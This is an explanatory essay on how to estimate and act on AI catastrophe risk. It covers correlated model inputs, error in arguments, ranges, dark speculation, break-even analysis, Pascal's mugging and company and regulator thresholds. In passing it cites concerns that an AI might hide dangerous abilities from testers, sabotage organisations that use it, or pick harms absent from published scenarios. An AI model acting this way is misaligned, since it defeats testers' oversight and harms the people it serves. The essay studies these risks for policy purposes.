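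The author replied that the distribution matters more than any average of it. He compared the problem to a house that may have been wired by a bad electrician. The chance of a fire is 50% a year if the electrician did the work and 1% if he didn't. An owner who knows this will find out who did the wiring instead of buying insurance suited to a medium risk. The same approach works for AI only if somebody can find out whether the risk is high or low before it is too late to act.

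### Inputs that move together

The first table assumed that learning one input would tell the modeller nothing about the other. Now suppose they always match, perhaps because both depend on how careful AI companies are. The risk is then either 1% or 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. If the inputs always take opposite values, the risk is 9% in every case. In general,

mean of the product = product of the means + covariance

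The covariance measures how much the two inputs vary together. In this example it is 0.16 times their correlation, so the mean can be anything from 25% − 16% = 9% to 25% + 16% = 41% without any change in either input's distribution.

The effect grows with the number of steps. In the example of Trump's nomination, where one unknown fact affected all six steps, it produced the gap between 1.6% and 27%.

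Picking a different respondent for each step, as the 2022 essay did, removes most of this correlation. Suppose a survey has two respondents. Ann says 10% for both steps and Ben says 90% for both, so Ann believes the risk is 1% and Ben believes it is 81%. Mixing their answers gives 9% half the time, which neither of them believes. Someone who thinks either Ann or Ben is right, but can't tell which, should say 41%.

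The author later checked how much this mattered by multiplying each respondent's own six answers. The table compares the results with those in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*.

| What the author did with the survey | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Asked for it directly and averaged the answers (geometric mean of odds) | 23.2% |
| Averaged each step in the same way, then multiplied | 18.7% |
| Multiplied each person's own answers, then took the mean | 17.3% |
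| Mixed the answers at random, then took the mean | 9.7% |
| Multiplied each person's own answers, then took the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mixed the answers at random, then took the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers cut the mean almost in half. The author considered that error tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. This is fair for the 1.6%, which rises only to 2.3% when the answers are kept together. The choice between the two kinds of average makes a much larger difference, as does the choice between asking people directly and multiplying their estimates for the six steps. The direct answers may include routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out, or respondents may not have noticed how small the product of their own estimates was.

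The Uncertain Future also treated a visitor's estimates as independent, which its builders admitted was wrong. If an emulation needs a copy of every neuron, it will need both more computing power and better brain scans. A visitor may also be too optimistic about all technologies at once. The builders warned that their model therefore gives too little probability to very early AI and to long stagnation.

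Correlation between the model's inputs can make both early brain copying and stagnation more likely. Copying the brain requires both hardware and knowledge. If each has a 20% chance of being ready by some early date, the chance that both are ready is 4% if they are independent and 20% if they are perfectly correlated. Stagnation requires both routes to AI to fail. If each has a 30% chance of failing by 2070, the chance that both fail is 9% if they are independent and 30% if they are perfectly correlated. But correlation also makes some bad results less likely, because it reduces the chance that brain copying fails for lack of just one of its two requirements.

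Modellers rarely have data on how a model's inputs are correlated. They can still run the model twice, once with independent inputs and once with inputs that all depend on a shared factor, and report both results.

### Allowing for a mistaken model

All of these calculations assume that the model has the right steps. Ord and colleagues point out that a calculated risk is really the risk on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

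P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion, but there is a 0.1% chance that its argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 0.1%. The chance that the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would be far more likely to have been unsound than sound.

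Correcting for the chance that an argument is unsound matters most when the estimated risk is tiny. A 0.1% chance that the argument is unsound hardly changes an estimate of 5%. But a speculative model of AI deserves far less trust than that, and when the chance of error is about 50%, the final estimate depends heavily on how large the risk is if the argument is unsound.

| Calculated risk | Chance the argument is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Overall risk |
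| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 5% | 0.1% | 20% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 20% | 12.5% |

Doubt about a model therefore raises a very low estimate, because almost any other value is higher, but it can move a middling estimate either way. Sempere's method of asking what the risk would be if the model were wrong uses this same formula. The formula doesn't supply that risk, and no one has a good way to estimate it for a situation the model failed to describe.

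For the chance that an argument is unsound, Ord and colleagues suggest looking at how often scientists make serious mistakes. One study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. An argument can also fail at three levels, so the chance that it is sound is

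P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations are correct)

If the theory, model and calculation behind an estimate have a 99%, 90% and 99% chance of being right, there is about a 12% chance that at least one is wrong. Scientists and engineers have made mistakes at each level. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody then knew that radioactivity heats the Earth. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

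Particle colliders provide the clearest example of a risk estimate too small to take at face value. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that the chance of its producing a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was 0.3%. The argument did contain an error. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but even if such collisions often destroyed planets, anyone able to check would be living on one that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected figure was even lower, below one in a trillion per year.

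*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. If there were a one in a trillion chance that the physics was wrong and the danger real, the risk would be 10²⁸ times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

A second argument can help if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Two independent arguments that each have a 0.1% chance of being unsound have a one-in-a-million chance of both being unsound. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in sequence: black holes should evaporate, any that didn't should be unable to shed their electric charge, and any that survived and shed their charge would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Models of AI risk rarely provide this kind of independent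 support for one another, because many share Carlsmith's premises or the same forecasts of when AI will arrive.

Ord and colleagues accept that the formula also applies to the argument for using it. They work out what would follow if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that people should take the report's one in a billion at face value. The overall risk would be about 0.1 × one in a million, or one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

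### One number or a range

Ord and colleagues asked what the safety of the Large Hadron Collider would require, rather than estimating the probability of a disaster. If society would accept an expected loss of at most 1,000 lives, in a world of 6.5 billion people, the risk has to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the risk given an unsound argument had to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument for it. A limit like this can be useful to someone who can't defend a single estimate.

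An imprecise probability replaces a single probability with a range or set of probabilities. A person who gives only the range "1% to 20%" declines to say which part of it is more likely, whereas a distribution over that range assigns a likelihood to each value and so always has a mean.

The main argument for ranges is that a single number doesn't show how little evidence supports it. The chance of drawing a red ball from an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls is 50%. Many people would also say 50% for an urn with an unknown mixture, though they know much less about it. Similarly, a 5% estimate for an AI catastrophe looks as well founded as a 5% estimate for a car breaking down. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* asks whether the single numbers in Ord's book imply more precision than he can justify, and suggests that even the order of magnitude may remain uncertain after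 a great deal of research. It also notes that the error can be lopsided. If the estimate is 10%, the true risk could be a hundred times lower but not a hundred times higher.

Combining all the low guesses, then all the high ones, gives too wide a range unless the guesses move together. In the toy model, this gave 0.125% to 6.4%, a factor of about fifty. If the three guesses are independent, they are unlikely to be all low or all high at once. If each is also lognormal, with its low and high values marking a 90% range, the 90% range for the risk is roughly 0.3% to 2.8%, a factor of about ten.

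People who prefer to give a range still have to decide what to do, as do people who refuse to estimate a risk at all. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large trials to draw on when they warned against launching it in 1986. The probabilities in such cases are often imprecise and contested, but people have to work with them when they can't avoid choosing.

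A cautious person could, for example, accept a bet only if it looks good at every probability in the range. This rule avoids bets that are sure to lose money, but it also turns down good ones. Suppose a woman puts the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at somewhere between 10% and 60%. One seller offers her a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if it arrives by then, and another offers a ticket for $60 that pays $100 if it doesn't. The first ticket is worth only $10 if the chance is 10%, and the second is worth only $40 if the chance is 60%, so she refuses both. Yet the two together cost $90 and are certain to pay $100, so at least one of them must be worth more than its price.

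She could buy both if she saw them side by side, so this is a problem with her rule and doesn't prove that she has a precise probability in mind. Being forced to choose doesn't make anyone better informed, so the woman can pick 35% when she has to decide and still tell others that 15% or 55% would have been just as reasonable. A modeller can likewise report the mean for people who have to act on it, along with the range and the assumptions that produce each end.

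### Scenarios nobody has listed

A range covers only the possibilities the modeller thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and their co-authors divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities. Carpenter and his co-authors argue that with the most advanced AI, people can't even complete the list. People also tend to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

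The proposed remedy, called dark speculation, begins with an agency writing a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency adds the result to its running estimate of the total risk, publishes it and writes another story. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A government programme has asked them to estimate their losses if a radioactive car bomb exploded on a particular street corner in Atlanta, although no such attack has ever happened anywhere.

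Each scenario adds its yearly rate multiplied by its average loss to the expected yearly loss. If the underwriters think that an attack on the power grid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $500 billion, it adds $500 million. If an analyst who relies on experience has a 30% chance of thinking of this attack, the analyst's estimate leaves out 70% of that on average, or $350 million a year. Carpenter and his co-authors conclude that people who don't speculate will systematically underestimate how often catastrophes happen.

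This conclusion depends on the basic model's assumption that the underwriters are right on average. If they give every strange story too high a probability, each new story adds to the error in the total, just as listing ten weak routes to disaster can inflate a disjunctive estimate. The paper proposes keeping the two groups separate so that the underwriters can view a frightening story sceptically and give it a probability close to zero. That helps only if the underwriters are less anxious than the writers, and the underwriters can't learn from experience because the events they assess haven't happened.

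The terrorism exercise is also a weaker precedent than it seems. Insurers use the buildings and workers they cover to estimate what a bomb would cost if it went off. They don't estimate how likely the bomb is, which is the harder part in the case of AI. A very detailed story makes the probability harder to estimate, since the chance of an attack on one street corner on one Tuesday morning is practically zero. Underwriters have to estimate the probability of the whole class of similar attacks, and someone has to check that the classes don't overlap before adding their probabilities.

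However many stories the agency writes, its list will miss some disasters. Modellers could estimate how many with a method biologists use to estimate how many animals they have missed. Suppose two teams working separately each list 20 scenarios and have 10 in common. Each team has found about half of what the other found, which suggests that there are about 40 scenarios in all. Together they have listed 30, so about 10 are missing. Teams that have read the same books will overlap more, which can make the list look more complete than it is. With 16 in common, the same calculation gives a total of 25, of which they have listed 24. The method also doesn't estimate how likely or how bad the missing scenarios are.

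Dark speculation assumes that disasters arrive at random and independently of one another. *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that real disasters may cluster, for instance after attackers discover a new weakness, or trigger one another, as when a power failure disrupts transport and then the financial markets. An AI that wanted to cause harm might also study the published scenarios and choose something that wasn't among them. Carpenter and his co-authors therefore suggest keeping some of the scenarios secret, although fewer people could then check the estimates.

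## What decisions can rest on a speculative estimate

Even a very rough estimate can be good enough for some decisions. Someone who is considering a safety measure only has to know whether the catastrophe is likely enough for the measure to pay for itself. Economists call this break-even analysis. If a measure costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a loss L, it is worth buying when the probability p of the catastrophe satisfies

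p > C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose the loss would be $10 trillion, roughly what Soares says Covid-19 cost, and the measure removes a tenth of the risk. Then r × L is 0.1 × $10 trillion = $1 trillion. A measure that costs $10 billion is worth buying if the probability is above 1%, and one that costs $500 million is worth buying if it is above 0.05%. If we can only say that the risk is between 0.5% and 20%, the cheaper measure is worth buying anywhere in that range. The more expensive one is worth buying at 20% but not at 0.5%, so the range alone doesn't settle whether to buy it.

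One of the two possible mistakes would cost much more than the other, though. Buying the $10 billion measure wastes $5 billion if the risk is 0.5%, while failing to buy it forgoes $190 billion if the risk is 20%. Someone who thinks these two values are equally likely should buy it. Finding out first which value is right would be worth at most $2.5 billion, because it has only a 50% chance of saving the $5 billion.

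American regulators already use break-even analysis when they can't put a figure on a rule's benefits. Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews such rules from 2009 to 2012, illustrates the method in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) with a clean-water rule that costs $200 million. If the rule slightly improves twenty small lakes, it costs $10 million per lake, which is hard to defend. If it greatly improves 200,000 bodies of water, it costs $1,000 for each, and the agency can reasonably go ahead without knowing exactly what clean water is worth.

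Sunstein thinks the method helps most when there is a lower or upper bound on the benefits. If a property company needs a rent of $800 a month per flat, and worse flats nearby already rent for $900, it can buy a block without knowing exactly what its flats will fetch. Without a bound, the analysis may amount to little more than a hunch. In another of his examples, an agency wants to spend $900 million on airport scanners and argues that a single terrorist attack could cost far more. If an attack would cost $90 billion, the scanners have to lower the chance of one by a percentage point to break even. The agency has to show that they would do so, and the calculation provides no evidence of that.

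Safety measures for AI have the same problem, because r is often harder to estimate than p. If the $500 million measure removes only a hundredth of the risk, p must be above 0.5%, which is the bottom of the range. If it removes a thousandth, p must be above 5%. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay pointed out that p is also unclear unless we know what people will do anyway. For an asteroid, forecasters can give the probability of impact if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, since companies try to make their products controllable as part of normal development.

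### Pascal's mugging

As the loss in the formula grows, the probability needed to justify a measure shrinks. If the loss includes everybody who might ever live, almost any probability is enough. Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and threatens to harm an astronomical number of people if the victim refuses. The victim doesn't believe the threat, but the mugger can always name a number large enough to justify paying under the formula.

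Karnofsky and Beckstead argued about this in August 2010, in the comments under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). Karnofsky said that lowering the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would be worth a lot of investment, but he wasn't convinced that any project he had heard of would have a worthwhile effect. It also bothered him that the arguments for these projects would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world or the people involved.

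Beckstead compared such a project to voting. In some swing states, a voter has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. He thought it unreasonable to dismiss voting as a case of Pascal's mugging. Suppose a project has the same chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He valued that percentage point at 70 million lives, counting only people already alive, so the project would save seven lives on average. He acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect, because millions of other people vote while few work on preventing extinction.

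Karnofsky answered that he did not object to low probabilities as such. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figure. But he would not act on a story about which he had "no sense of an event's probability", except that it seemed very unlikely. Beckstead replied that people can often be confident of a lower bound even when they can't defend a single number. He didn't know how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he would put the odds at no less than 1 in 1,000 and bet accordingly. He thought many existential risks also had probabilities above some low threshold, such as one in a million or one in a thousand.

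Karnofsky was not persuaded. He couldn't comfortably put the Singularity Institute's chance of success above any threshold, however tiny, though he accepted that somebody who felt sure it was above 0.01% should reach a different conclusion. Beckstead had offered a lower bound for p, the probability of the catastrophe, but Karnofsky's doubts were mainly about r, the share of the risk a donation would remove. A lower bound for r is harder to defend because a project can backfire. Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what would happen if a charity trying to prevent the end of life brought it about. If r could be negative, knowing that p is at least one in a thousand doesn't show that the donation is worthwhile.

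One way to check whether an argument depends on astronomical numbers is to leave out future generations. American agencies value preventing a death at about $9 million because, as Sunstein explains, people will pay about $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. About 340 million people live in the United States, so lowering the chance that all of them die by one in a million would save 340 lives on average, worth about $3 billion. If the risk is at least 0.5%, a measure could achieve this by removing just one five-thousandth of it. The case for such a measure doesn't depend on astronomical numbers, as Pascal's mugging does, but it still requires a reason to think the measure would work.

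### What a government has to justify

Donors can act on a hunch because they are spending their own money. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments have to justify the estimates they act on. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because people can ignore them, but a policymaker who acts on a probability has to explain it to the public and can do so only if the forecaster has explained it first. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". The need for an explanation is greater when a policy burdens people heavily and unequally. A ban on openly releasing AI models, for example, would require the people who benefit from them to make a sacrifice because of a danger that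 many of them doubt.

They are also wary of break-even analysis, because with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify spending vastly more on safety and perhaps stopping AI development altogether. They think it would be very unwise to do this based on numbers with no sound method behind them. Officials may also interpret the numbers differently from forecasters. Lina Khan, while chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%.

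An accurate estimate would not answer this objection if nobody could explain where it came from. The objection is strongest against bans and other coercive measures, and much weaker against spending on research, which restricts nobody. But it puts the burden of justification only on people who want restrictions. People who might die in an AI disaster haven't agreed to the risk, and reasonable people can also reject the belief that the risk is negligible. Even when experts disagree about how likely a nuclear accident is, governments expect a company to show that its reactor is safe before building it beside a town.

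Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The table compares two hypothetical measures, again for a loss of $10 trillion. The cheap one costs $500 million and reduces the risk by a tenth, and the strict one costs $100 billion and reduces it by half.

| True risk | Net benefit of the cheap measure | Net benefit of the strict measure |
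| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −$0.5 billion | −$100 billion |
| 0.5% | $4.5 billion | −$75 billion |
| 5% | $49.5 billion | $150 billion |
| 20% | $199.5 billion | $900 billion |

The cheap measure can't lose more than $500 million, so it fits their description fairly well. But if the risk is 20%, choosing it over the strict measure forgoes about $700 billion. A government that wanted to keep its worst possible regret small would choose the strict measure, which is only about $80 billion worse than the cheap one if the risk is 0.5%. Both choices could count as robust, so a government can't use robustness alone to decide between them.

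Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe robust decision making, a formal version of this approach. Analysts test each option against many plausible futures and judge it by several measures of success. Planners often use it for climate change and natural disasters, but hardly anyone has tested it on decisions about the most advanced AI. Ziosi and colleagues consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for such decisions because the uncertainty is great and many harms are hard to quantify.

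### Waiting for evidence

A government could also do nothing until the evidence improves. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. Beckstead made a similar point in 2010, when he wrote to Karnofsky that ignoring these risks "is also a choice".

Aviation and nuclear power became safer largely because people learned from accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why this may not work for AI. The first serious accident might be irreversible, AI could improve faster than the safeguards, and an AI system might hide dangerous abilities from its testers.

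The cost of waiting depends on the same probability that the government finds too uncertain to use. Suppose the strict measure's $100 billion is spread evenly over twenty years, and so is the risk. Waiting five years saves $25 billion. If the total risk is 5%, a quarter of it falls within those five years, and the measure would have removed half of that quarter. The expected cost of waiting is then

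0.05 × 0.25 × 0.5 × $10 trillion = $62.5 billion

At a total risk of 0.5%, waiting costs only about $6 billion. Waiting makes sense if the risk is low, or if good evidence is likely to arrive before most of the danger does. Governments and companies can reduce the cost of waiting by deciding in advance what evidence would make them act, which is roughly how AI companies' safety policies work.

### Limits on probability and limits on ability

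Older industries often limit the probability of an accident directly. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have to add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies include such thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not release a model with "High" ability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must have safeguards in place while it is still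 developing the model.

Stelling and colleagues examined twelve companies' policies and found that none expressed acceptable risk as a combination of severity and probability. Some did define severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For misuse, xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Neither company says what probability of such a disaster it would accept. A company that would accept an annual chance of 1% could publish the same definition as one that would accept only one in a million.

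*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that it is easier to evaluate what a model can do than how much risk it creates. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a risk model that covers every possible scenario is extremely difficult to build, so companies should begin with a few scenarios. It also recommends making thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed them. Evaluators can agree on a model's exam score much more easily than on how many people will want to start an epidemic.

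*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests combining the two approaches by using a limit on risk to help set the limit on ability. Righetti's model of lone attackers shows how this might work. His central estimate is that AI would add 0.85 percentage points to the yearly risk if it helped people plan and enabled another 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work. Suppose a regulator will accept an increase of only 0.01 percentage points. If the risk rises in proportion to the number of graduates enabled, AI would cross the limit once it enabled about another 0.12% of them.

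A trial of 153 novices, like the one Active Site ran, could not detect an effect that small. The 0.12% is also no more certain than Righetti's estimates, which have very wide ranges. A regulator could use the calculation to explain why a limit should be strict, but would have to set the limit largely by judgment.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds leave out much of what determines the risk. The same model is more dangerous if more people want to misuse it or if society's defences weaken. Many companies also judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline, such as a competitor's product. If ten successive releases each raise the total risk by 10%, every company can truthfully say that it added little, but the total has grown 2.6-fold.

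### Ratings without numbers

Anthropic has tried to assess the overall risk from its models, but it mostly describes that risk in words. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out capability thresholds and recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't follow. The company says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It also says it can't commit to following all of its recommendations for the industry if its competitors don't.

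In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of its AI sabotaging an organisation that uses it as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from automated research as "very low". The company concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because staying at the frontier lets it do things that benefit the public. In a footnote, the company says it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally. Outsiders can't check the cost-benefit test without figures for the risk and the benefits. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

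Anthropic's next report, in August, contained something closer to a Fermi-style estimate. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, explains that the company divided the risk from misaligned AI into several types and wrote the main ones as products of three factors. It rated most of the factors with words such as "low" and "somewhat low". The breakdown shows which claims the conclusion depends on, but verbal ratings can't be multiplied. If "low" means 1%, two low factors give 1 in 10,000, and if it means 10%, they give 1 in 100. The same report raised the overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Those words don't show whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

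Capability tests also have problems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident than before in its assessment of an internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Axios also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI did not need a probability of catastrophe to decide this, but its thresholds had become outdated quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI considered its original framework, most of it written in December 2023, obsolete for AI that can hack on its own.

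### Regulators and insurers

Regulators have often relied on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is even easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models above 10²⁶ (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). Officials can check how much computation was used without any theory of how a catastrophe would happen, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

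Lawmakers have also built on the companies' own policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The framework notes that the company's main safety policy may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the legal limits on computation. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a company promises only to keep risks "acceptable", it is hard to show that it has broken that promise.

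Insurers need numbers because they have to set a premium. Carpenter and his co-authors propose in *Dark Speculation* that underwriters put probabilities on imagined AI disasters, and they expect governments to need similar estimates if taxpayers end up covering some of the losses. They contrast AI with new medicines. A regulator who worries that a drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and what it costs, and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. For AI, underwriters would have to estimate both the harm and its frequency.

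An insurer can work from a poor estimate if it limits what it will pay. If it caps a policy at $100 million and charges $1 million a year, it breaks even, before expenses, when the chance of a full payout is 1% a year. If the true chance is 20%, the insurer has charged far too little, but it can't lose more than $100 million on the policy. A government that underestimates the risk of a catastrophe can't cap the damage.
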